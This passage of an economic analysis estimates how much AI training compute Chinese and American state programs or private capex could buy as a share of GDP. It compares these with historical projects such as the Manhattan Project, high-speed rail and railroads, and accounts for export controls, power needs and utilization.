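These shares overstate spending on the campaign because they count everything the state built in those provinces. The provinces already received about a third of construction investment before 1964, so the campaign itself added closer to 2% of GDP a year. The 2% figure is the better benchmark for forecasting the cost of a new national priority, while the 5% figure shows how much investment the planners controlled.

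Much of the spending on the Third Front produced little. Naughton estimated that by the late 1980s Chinese industrial output was 10% to 15% lower than it would have been without the program, because remote factories were expensive to build and supply.

### Dams, canals and railways

China's National Audit Office put the cost of the Three Gorges project at about 207 billion yuan, including power lines and the resettlement of more than a million people. That total is fairly reliable, but the average share of GDP depends on how it is calculated, as it does for the interstates. If the government spent the same amount every year, the yearly shares average 0.10% instead of 0.06%.

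The first phase of the South-North Water Transfer, which carries water from the Yangtze basin to the dry north, cost one and a half times as much in yuan but a similar share of GDP, because the economy had grown.

High-speed rail is a better precedent for AI infrastructure because China built it quickly and on a national scale. In a 2019 review, the World Bank counted about 25,000 km of lines at the end of 2017 and put the cost at $17 million to $21 million per kilometer. After a stimulus program expanded railway construction, total spending on it reached just over 700 billion yuan in 2010, or 1.7% of GDP. The peak in the table is based on the assumption that between half and three-quarters of this went to high-speed lines.

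Even under one-party rule, total railway investment fell about 30% in 2011, after the government dismissed the railway minister for corruption and a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people. Investment later recovered in yuan, but not as a share of GDP.

### Who pays in China

The GDP shares for American spending mostly count money that Congress appropriated or that came from a dedicated tax. In China, much of the money for a state project never appears in the government's budget. Banks lend it, state-owned companies spend it, and local governments supply the land.

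The banks matter most. *Red Ink*, a study from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy 2022), reports that about 60% of Chinese banking assets belong to banks in which governments hold at least half of the equity. The Communist Party also influences lending by choosing senior bankers and issuing guidance. The national railway company borrowed heavily to build its network and owes roughly 6 trillion yuan. How much of this debt the state ends up bearing depends on how much passenger fares eventually repay.

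Local governments control the supply of urban land. They sell the right to use it, often at low prices to industries they favor, and borrow through companies they own. A city that sells land rights cheaply to a data center supports it without recording any spending.

China invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. An AI program costing 1% of GDP would take about 2.5% of total investment in China and about 5% in the United States. Chinese leaders could therefore fund such a program by redirecting loans from property or railways, with no new tax and little effect on household consumption.

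### Is industrial policy 1.7% or 4% of GDP?

China's support for favored industries is another possible precedent. DiPippo and colleagues estimate that it came to at least 1.73% of GDP in 2019, or $248 billion, slightly more than SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending that year. The Wall Street Journal (2022) reported their figures for other countries, including 0.39% for the United States and 0.67% for South Korea. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, estimates the cost of China's support at about 4% of GDP a year.

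Much of the gap probably comes from unlisted private firms. DiPippo and colleagues found 437 billion yuan of direct subsidies in 2019, or 0.44% of GDP. State firms received 304 billion of this and listed private firms the rest. Unlisted private firms, for which there were no data, count as zero. State firms produce about a quarter of GDP, so if the rest of the economy received subsidies at the same rate as they did, the total would be about 1.2 trillion yuan, or 1.2% of GDP. CSIS also left unlisted private firms out of its main estimate of tax breaks. Cash subsidies and tax breaks make up most of the IMF staff's 4%.

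Estimates of cheap credit and land vary too. CSIS valued state firms' low interest rates at about 0.5% of GDP, half the IMF's earlier estimate. It valued cheap land at 0.21% of GDP. The IMF had found more than 1% for 2010 to 2015, though the subsidy was shrinking. Kennedy, one of the CSIS authors, later changed some assumptions and got 4.9% of GDP, according to The Wire China.

The CSIS figure of 1.73% is therefore best read as a floor, and about 4% as a more realistic total. The CSIS figure is still better for comparing China with the United States, because the same study measured both countries.

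Both figures measure subsidies, not investment, so they don't show how much money the state can direct to one industry. Suppose state banks lent 1 trillion yuan, about 0.7% of GDP, for data centers at an interest rate half a percentage point below the market rate. The subsidy would be 5 billion yuan a year, or 0.004% of GDP, but the loans would pay for 1 trillion yuan of buildings and chips.

State investment funds show the same difference. CSIS counted only 10% of the funds' investment as a subsidy, or 70 billion yuan in 2018. The funds therefore invested about 700 billion yuan that year, or 0.8% of GDP, across all industries.

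The national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, is the closest of these programs to AI. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Together the three rounds equal about 0.06% of GDP from 2014 through 2024. Local governments and state banks have added more, so state support for chipmaking is higher than this, but nobody has published a reliable total.

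### What China spends on AI now

Chinese official statistics do not separate AI data centers from other investment. The best available estimate is a mid-2025 Bank of America forecast that AI capital expenditure would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in 2025, or 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP, with up to 400 billion yuan coming from the government. The total is about the same share of GDP as high-speed rail spending averaged.

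Juniewicz's estimate for the United States, 0.8% of GDP, is for early 2026 and covers somewhat different items, so it is only roughly comparable to the forecast for China. China's share may also have risen since that forecast.

### What 1% of Chinese GDP would buy

In late 2025, the IMF estimated China's GDP for the year at about $19.4 trillion at market exchange rates and $41 trillion at purchasing-power parity (PPP). A PPP rate converts currencies so that the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. China's economy looks larger at PPP because many things are cheaper there. One percent of its GDP, about 1.4 trillion yuan, is about $194 billion at the market rate or $410 billion at PPP.

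The right rate depends on what the program buys:

| Purchase | Which rate to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | Market rate | Foreign sellers set prices in dollars |
| Domestic chips | Neither; use computing speed per yuan | Chinese chips differ in quality as well as price |
| Construction | Close to PPP | Labor and most materials are local |
| Electricity | Market rate for power bills, closer to PPP for new plants | Industrial power costs about as much as in the US, but plants are cheaper to build |

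If the program spends 80% of its budget on imported chips, the share Berg and Ho assume for hardware, $155 billion goes to chips and $39 billion to buildings and power. At PPP, the $39 billion would buy what costs about $82 billion in the United States. The whole program would then match an American budget of about $237 billion, much closer to the market figure than to the PPP one.

The program would match a smaller American budget if it had to use domestic chips that were worse value. If those chips offered half the computing speed per dollar at the market exchange rate, the hardware would be worth $78 billion and the whole program about $160 billion. Converting all Chinese spending at PPP would more than double that total. However, even the price of a domestic chip partly reflects the market exchange rate, because chipmakers import some of their equipment and materials.

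### How export controls limit what the money buys

US export controls and China's own import limits cap how many chips a Chinese buyer can get, whatever its budget. These calculations leave out those caps and assume that China can buy as many chips as it can pay for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule from January, lets exporters apply to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials review these applications case by case and normally refuse applications for more powerful chips. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of the amount shipped to US customers. This allowance will stop growing as American buyers move to newer chips.

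The performance limit is also fixed. If performance per dollar outside China keeps growing 1.49x a year while the permitted chips stay the same in price and speed, the gap reaches 3.3x after three years. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* already describes the H200 as two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. The United States also charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through on their way to China. If buyers pay the full tariff, they get 20% fewer chips for the same money.

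China has restricted chip imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 chips under US licenses, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them.

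At an assumed price of $30,000 each, all the chips in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion, about 12% of the $155 billion hardware budget above. A Chinese state program could perhaps get the Chinese government's approval to import them, but it would still have most of that budget left to spend.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The United States restricted this too, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

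That amount equals only about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the same assumed price, those chips would cost roughly $23 million. Data centers already above that amount have 90 days to get a license. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license now, unless the buyer is an American company.

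The effect of the November rule is uncertain because officials will judge applications case by case and have not said what they will approve. If China lost all its remote access, it would need a third more domestic computing to compensate. A secret state program would lose less than a company would, because it would probably avoid foreign data centers.

Smuggling weakens US export controls on chips. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. A social media post is weak evidence. A government would also find it much harder to smuggle in $155 billion worth of chips than a company would to smuggle in a few thousand chips.

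Most of the budget would therefore have to go to domestic chips. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, so supply depends mainly on factories in China. More money can pay for new factories, but these take years to build, and US controls also cover much of the equipment they need. For the next few years, a forecast of Chinese training compute should start from the number of chips China can make or import, and use the share of GDP only to check that the government could afford them.

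## The private AI build-out

American technology companies now spend more on AI, as a share of US GDP, than the government spent on the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or Apollo (just under 0.5%) in their most expensive years. Estimates of this spending for 2026 range from 0.8% to 2.8% of GDP, or 3.5% if they include software.

### From 2.8% of GDP to about 1%

The higher estimates start from the capital expenditure (capex) of five companies that build most AI data centers: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), these companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, they would spend about $920 billion in a full year, or 2.8% of GDP.

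This share uses a GDP of about $32.6 trillion, based on assumed growth of 6% a year since 2025. The Overshoot (2026), an economics newsletter, reports that GDP grew 6% in dollar terms over the year to the first quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the third-quarter pace at 6.2%.

The share for all of 2026 will be lower, because spending rose during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own forecasts and gets $720 billion to $740 billion without Oracle. Adding about $65 billion for Oracle brings the total to roughly 2.5% of GDP. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, use slightly older forecasts and get 2.4%, up from 1.2% in 2025.

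All these shares divide worldwide spending by US GDP, and that spending includes warehouses, offices and ordinary servers. For two quarters, the table excludes foreign and non-AI spending and compares the result with Epoch AI's estimate, which starts from official US statistics.

| What the share counts | First quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies' capex worldwide | 2.0% | 2.8% |
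| The part spent in the United States | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| The same, without ordinary spending | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Epoch AI's measure | 0.8% | About 0.9% |

The second row assumes that 70% of the spending is in the United States, the share that Epoch AI uses for networking equipment. The third row subtracts what the companies were spending before the boom. Their combined capex was $155 billion in 2022, according to Wachter and Wachter, and the table assumes that it has stayed at that level, with 70% of it in the United States.

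The third-quarter figure in the last row is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's published first-quarter figure. Computers are the largest part of Epoch AI's measure, and FRED's *Private fixed investment* shows that investment in them rose from $384 billion a year in the first quarter to $406 billion in the second. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in all information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. If investment in computers grew as fast, and investment in construction and networking did not change, the AI share reached about 0.9%.

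The two methods' estimates differed by 0.3 points in the first quarter and 0.7 points in the third. Imports don't explain the gap, because the official investment figures include imported machines. Timing probably explains some of it, since a company can pay for equipment before anyone installs it. The official figures may also be too low, because computer parts are hard to capture in them, according to Apricitas (2026), another economics newsletter. Finally, the companies may be building more abroad than the 70% assumption allows.

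Company capex also leaves out some AI spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) notes that large technology companies increasingly lease data centers, which their capex may not include. Wachter and Wachter found that xAI and four smaller data-center companies spent another $38 billion in 2025.

A reasonable range for AI investment in the United States in late 2026 is therefore 0.9% to 1.6% of GDP, or two to four times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The same subtractions give about 0.5% for 2025, so private spending passed Apollo's peak only recently.

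Two other published figures are higher because they cover more. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy TS Lombard that attributes over 80% of an $800 billion world total to the United States. That share may include American companies' data centers abroad. Apricitas's figure of 3.5% of GDP includes all software investment, which makes up about 70% of its total and is mostly not AI.

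### Railroads and telecoms

Investment in American railroads came close to 6% of GDP only in the early 1870s. It averaged 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s, and fell to 0.3% in the depression that followed the financial crisis of 1893. Justin Fox gives these shares in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), using investment figures that the economist Melville Ulmer compiled in 1960. The 6% that commentators often cite for the nineteenth century is therefore a peak-year share, and a rough one, because economists have had to reconstruct GDP for that period.

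| Boom | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railroads, highest year | Nearly 6% |
| Railroads, average of the 1870s and 1880s | 2.4% |
| Telecoms, peak around 2000 | 1% to 1.5% |
| All information technology, including software, late 2000 | 4.6% |
| AI in the United States, late 2026 | 0.9% to 1.6% |

Wachter and Wachter conclude that AI investment in 2026 is far above the telecom peak, which they put at about 1.5% of GDP. That is true of the companies' worldwide capex, but spending within the United States is about level with the telecom boom and well below the railroads' average over two decades.

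The telecom boom was also part of a wider rush to buy computers and software. Investment in computers alone was about 1.0% of GDP in 2000, compared with 1.3% in the second quarter of 2026. When the boom ended, computer investment fell by a quarter in a year, and according to FRED it did not return to its 2000 peak in dollars until 2012. A forecast that treats current private spending as a permanent minimum could be badly wrong.

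### What a state program would change

Suppose companies spend 1% of GDP a year on AI in the United States, about $326 billion, and the government starts a program that takes the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, 0.4%, or about $130 billion. How much extra computing the country gets depends on how the companies respond.

If private companies keep spending as before, the government program increases the country's computing purchases by 40%. If they cut one dollar for every dollar the government spends, total spending stays the same. The interstate highway program was between these cases, with total spending on the routes rising by about 70 cents for each extra federal dollar.

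The government could also redirect computing that companies already own, by renting it or by using emergency powers to claim it. It probably couldn't keep taking chips without paying, because companies would stop buying them. A fair annual rent might be 30% of the purchase price, with 20% to write off the chips over five years and 10% as the owner's return. Renting 40% of a year's new chips would then cost 0.12% of GDP in the first year, instead of the 0.4% needed to buy them.

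The table shows one year's purchases, scaled so that the total companies would buy without a program equals 100. For simplicity, it assumes that every dollar buys the same amount of computing.

| Case | State pays (GDP) | Companies buy (GDP) | Total new computing | State controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0% | 1.0% | 100 | 0 |
| Adds to private spending | 0.4% | 1.0% | 140 | 40 |
| Replaces 30 cents per dollar | 0.4% | 0.88% | 128 | 40 |
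| Replaces it fully | 0.4% | 0.6% | 100 | 40 |
| Redirects 40% of new chips | 0.12% | 1.0% | 100 | 40 |
| Redirects all new chips | 0.3% | 1.0% | 100 | 100 |

Even in the best case for total computing, the gain is small compared with recent private growth. The five companies' capex doubled in a year, and at that pace it would rise 40% in about six months without any state program. But a program costing about 2% of GDP, the share that nuclear forces took during the Cold War, could triple the total.

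Redirecting chips adds nothing to the total but could increase the size of the largest training run the most. Amazon accounted for a third of the five companies' capex in the latest quarter. If it also bought a third of the new AI chips, a state program controlling 40 units would have only slightly more than Amazon. A program that pooled everyone's new chips would have three times as much as Amazon. It could also use chips that companies had installed in earlier years, while a program that bought its own would have to wait for delivery.

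The government only partly controls which of these cases occurs. If chipmakers cannot increase production, a program meant to add computing will mostly take chips from private buyers. Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same chips twice. If the government pays a cloud company to build a cluster, the hardware may appear in both the federal budget and the company's capex.

### How much further private finance can go

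The companies' own earnings no longer cover the whole build-out. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations generated $542.9 billion. It was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

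The shortfall was larger in the latest quarter, at $31.8 billion. The companies generated about $199 billion in operating cash, equal to 2.4% of GDP at an annual rate, but only Microsoft generated enough to cover its own capex. Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capex and generated $42.4 billion in operating cash.

Cutting payments to shareholders can't close the gap. The companies have already reduced share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over nine months. They paid another $37 billion in dividends, which they are reluctant to cut. Further growth therefore has to come from higher earnings, cash reserves or outside investors.

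Operating cash flow grew 29% over the year. If it grows that much again, the five companies will generate roughly $960 billion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimate the companies' 2027 capex at $1,090 billion, though none has issued a formal forecast for that year. After paying dividends, the companies would need about $180 billion from other sources, or 0.5% of GDP. If capex instead doubled again, to about $1,600 billion, they would need nearly $700 billion, or 2% of GDP.

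They could probably raise the smaller sum. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt, and Alphabet raised about $41 billion from debt and share sales. At that rate, the two would raise around $360 billion a year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report, says that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities and that SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in 2027. An August case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

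Investors have since become more nervous. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-center companies to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. The customers were more confident. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

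Wachter and Wachter use the companies' investment plans to work out what they must expect to earn. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth is expected to earn just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require:

Expected earnings per dollar of equipment = required return + depreciation

Each additional unit of equipment normally earns less than the last, so a company would plan a much larger stock only if it expected the equipment to become more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment they project for 2027. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to US growth by 2030. In their scenarios with further jumps in productivity, the increase is as much as 58 points.

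At the 30% annual rate used for rent above, the roughly $800 billion the companies are investing in 2026 would have to earn about $240 billion a year before depreciation. Their operating cash flow has been rising by about $160 billion a year. Not all of that increase comes from AI, and some of the investment is for other businesses, but the comparison suggests that earnings must grow faster than they have so far.

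The calculation gives the returns that would make the spending rational, which may differ from the returns companies expect. A company might overinvest because it fears falling behind a competitor or because its managers are too optimistic. The factor of 2.7 also depends on the paper's own estimate of 2027 capex. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow with their investment.

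A government could keep buying chips after private investors had stopped, because it doesn't need to earn a profit on them. A state program that began then would displace little private spending, so it would be more likely to raise total spending than one that began while companies were still buying every chip they could get.

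## What each share of GDP would buy in training compute

A state program that spent 0.4% of US GDP a year, the Manhattan Project's peak share, could in three years buy enough hardware for a training run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP at 2025 prices, or 3 × 10^29 at late-2026 prices. At the wartime share of 40%, it could afford a run a hundred times larger. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that chip prices stay fixed however many chips the program buys. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

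### Berg and Ho's calculation, step by step

The table follows Berg and Ho's estimate from dollars to FLOP for a program that spends 0.8% of GDP, NASA's peak share.

| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | – | $244 billion |
| Part spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Speed per dollar | × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Three years of purchases | × 3.99 | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
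| A run of 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Utilization | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | × 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

The factor of 3.99 is 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, because each year's budget buys 30% more speed than the last. The final doubling accounts for the use of numbers with fewer bits, which chips process faster.

Berg and Ho checked the first estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, which would give the country hardware equivalent to about 27 million H100s. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that forecasters now use as a unit of computing speed. They estimated that a 100-day training run on all this hardware would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, two and a half times the first estimate.

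That conversion looks too high. At 40% utilization and 8-bit speed, 27 million H100s would perform 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, and reaching 3 × 10^29 would require 65% utilization. Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10^29 is close to the lower number.

The budget in the first calculation buys the equivalent of 17 million H100s. The two methods assume similar spending, $244 billion and about $230 billion a year, so comparing them mainly tests the estimate of how many chips the money buys. Their results differ by a factor of 1.6, which is good agreement for a forecast of this kind.

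### Other shares, and late-2026 prices

The result scales easily to other shares of GDP, but updating the inputs takes more care because the original price-performance figure and the newer figures cover different things. Berg and Ho's 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar implies about $45,000 per H100. Epoch AI puts the chip alone at $26,000 in 2025, so the higher price probably includes servers and networking. On those numbers, chips take about 58% of the hardware budget and 46% of the whole budget, which the late-2026 column rounds to half.

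Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used, so dividing by eight gives the 8-bit speed, 1.75 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Performance per nominal dollar grows 45% a year, which raises the speed to 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s by the end of 2026. The late-2026 column uses that figure, a GDP of $32.6 trillion and further improvement of 45% a year. It keeps Berg and Ho's assumptions of 100 days of training, 40% utilization and three years of equal budgets.

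These inputs imply a total cost of about $15,600 per H100-equivalent of compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected in April 2025 that the cost would be $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027, so the updated price is plausible, if a little low.

**Upper bound on one training run, at fixed prices**

| Share of US GDP, each year for three years | Berg and Ho's inputs (FLOP) | Late-2026 inputs (FLOP) | H100-equivalents, late-2026 inputs |
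|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5.9 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 38 million |
| 1% | 1.5 × 10^29 | 6.5 × 10^29 | 95 million |
| 2% | 3.0 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 190 million |
| 10% | 1.5 × 10^30 | 6.5 × 10^30 | 950 million |
| 40% | 5.9 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 3.8 billion |

The newer inputs raise every estimate by a factor of 4.4, almost entirely because computing has become cheaper. Berg and Ho used the price of an H100, but by the end of 2025 most spending went to newer chips, and the average chip gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would now buy more than twice as much compute as NASA's share did in their estimate.

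The bottom rows would require far more chips than the industry could supply soon. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 10% row would require almost fifty times that many.

### A hundredfold range is about three years of growth

Spending 40% of GDP, as in a world war, would buy 100 times as much training compute as spending 0.4%, as in a secret weapons program. Training compute has recently grown 5x a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. At 4x, the low end of Epoch AI's confidence interval, it takes 3.3 years. Once spending levels off and only hardware improves, it takes more than eleven years.

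Smaller increases in spending gain correspondingly less time. If training compute grows 5x a year, going from 0.4% to 2% of GDP, or from the Manhattan Project to something like the whole Cold War nuclear arsenal, gains one year, and going from 2% to 10% gains another.

### Would all the chips work on one run?

Berg and Ho assume that every chip works on one training run for 100 days, which uses 27% of the computing those chips could do in a year. AI companies devote a smaller share of their computing to final runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

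OpenAI also used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A secret state project could avoid serving customers, but it would still need experiments to learn which ideas work at a larger scale. If its final run got 10% of a year's computing, the estimate for 0.8% of GDP would fall from 1.2 × 10^29 to 4.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Dean expected training runs to take about 20% of a leading company's computing by the end of 2027, which would give 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP.

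The true reduction may be smaller than the spending shares suggest. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. Even so, a program that spent 1% of GDP and divided its computing as OpenAI did would have a slightly smaller final run than one that spent 0.4% of GDP and used all its computing for the final run.

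Pooling three years of purchases is a less doubtful assumption, since chips still work after three years, but the program would have to wait for all the chips to arrive. If it started the run after the first year, it would have a quarter of the full pool's speed, enough for 3.0 × 10^28 FLOP. The third year's chips alone supply 42% of the full pool's speed. The program would also have to coordinate one run across about a dozen sites as large as the biggest AI data center of 2026, or build a single site as large as all of them combined.

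### The power estimate

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), a little more than New York City uses on average. They thought the United States could supply this from 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027. But 7.4 GW is only 274 watts per H100-equivalent, which is implausibly low.

In their notes, Berg and Ho allow 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and another 10% for cooling and other overheads, or about 1,400 watts per chip. They also assume that energy efficiency improves 40% a year. At that rate, it would take almost five years for the average chip to become five times as efficient as an H100, which is what a drop from 1,400 watts to 274 would require if it came from efficiency alone. The notes also list a utilization of 0.4. If Berg and Ho multiplied chip power by that figure, efficiency would only have to double,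 which would take about two years and fit their timetable.

The 27 million H100-equivalents need 18.5 GW, or 685 watts each. Multiplying this power by the 40% utilization rate would be a mistake, because a chip running at 40% of its rated arithmetic speed can still draw most of its rated power while it moves data or waits for other chips.

Other figures support the correction. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-center capacity at the end of 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, or about 1,090 watts per H100-equivalent. Dean projected 550 watts for 2027.

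The compute calculation does not include power, so the correction does not change the estimate of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP if enough electricity is available. The 17 million H100-equivalents in that estimate would need about 12 GW. With only 7.4 GW, the program could run 11 million of them and train a model with 7.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

The extra power would cost little compared with the chips. Berg and Ho put the cost of generating capacity at about $8 billion for 7.4 GW, so 18.5 GW would cost around $20 billion, less than a tenth of one year's budget. Building it in time would be harder. They cite an earlier finding that power plants above 3 GW take about five years to build. At the largest shares of GDP, there would not be enough power for the run. Even at Dean's 550 watts, the run in the 40% row with late-2026 inputs would need about 2,100 GW, and he puts total US generating capacity at about 1,300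 GW.

### How much each assumption matters

Berg and Ho's 40% utilization is somewhat optimistic. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a Chinese-market version of the H100 with slower connections, and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and much of the time goes to generating attempts. The doubling for 8-bit arithmetic is also uncertain, because only one of the Chinese models in their sample trained that way.

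A longer training run could raise the estimate. Epoch AI thinks runs become uneconomic beyond about nine months. A nine-month run would use 2.7 times as much compute as a 100-day run, but it would leave the chips free for experiments for only three months of the year.

The table changes one assumption at a time in the estimate for 0.8% of GDP.

| Changed assumption | Multiply by | Result (FLOP) |
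|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| One year of purchases | 0.25 | 3.0 × 10^28 |
| Final run gets 10% of a year's computing | 0.37 | 4.3 × 10^28 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.5 | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| 7.4 GW of power at 685 watts each | 0.62 | 7.4 × 10^28 |
| 25% utilization | 0.63 | 7.4 × 10^28 |
| Nine-month run | 2.7 | 3.2 × 10^29 |

Together, the first two changes reduce the estimate elevenfold, to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. That is a bigger difference than the one between spending 0.4% and 2% of GDP. Forecasters who carefully base the share of GDP on history but assume that every chip works on one run have probably put their effort into the wrong input.

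### Compared with the runs and clusters of 2026

Few companies now publish enough about their models for outsiders to estimate training compute, so some runs may have been larger than Grok 4's. If the frontier has grown 5x a year since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run in late 2026 would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Even Berg and Ho's lower budget would pay for a run about fifteen times that size.

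The gap to existing hardware is smaller. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing speed of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. With the same assumptions about utilization and precision, it could perform 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 could perform 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP in that time, slightly more than Berg and Ho's program for 0.8% of GDP.

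OpenAI may soon have hardware on the scale of Berg and Ho's smaller program. Its computing speed quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, the company would end the year with the equivalent of about 7 million H100s. A 100-day run on all of them could perform 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, four-fifths of what that program's 0.4% of GDP would buy with Berg and Ho's inputs.

A state program that started now would therefore have to overtake the largest training runs while they kept growing quickly. The next table uses the late-2026 estimates to show when the largest run would reach each level without such a program, if growth continued from Grok 4 at either rate.

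| Share of GDP | Compute (FLOP) | Reached at 5x a year | Reached at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.6 × 10^29 | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 |
| 1% | 6.5 × 10^29 | End of 2029 | Late 2030 |
| 2% | 1.3 × 10^30 | Mid-2030 | Early 2031 |
| 10% | 6.5 × 10^30 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 |
| 40% | 2.6 × 10^31 | Spring 2032 | Mid-2033 |

A program that bought chips from 2027 to 2029 would finish its 100-day training run in the spring of 2030. To match the frontier by then, it would have to spend about 0.6% of GDP a year if frontier training compute grew 4x a year, or 1.7% if it grew 5x. If it spent only the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, it would fall behind in both cases.

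The trend may not last that long. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers will have used up much of their room to increase their share of the world's chips. After that, 4x growth would require total AI investment, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. If private spending levels off first, a program costing 0.4% of GDP could still produce the world's largest training run.

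A government could also give the largest AI project more compute without buying any. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing American AI computing under one organization would give that project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, about the same gain as raising the budget from 0.4% of GDP to 2%.

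## Why the money would buy less compute than the arithmetic says

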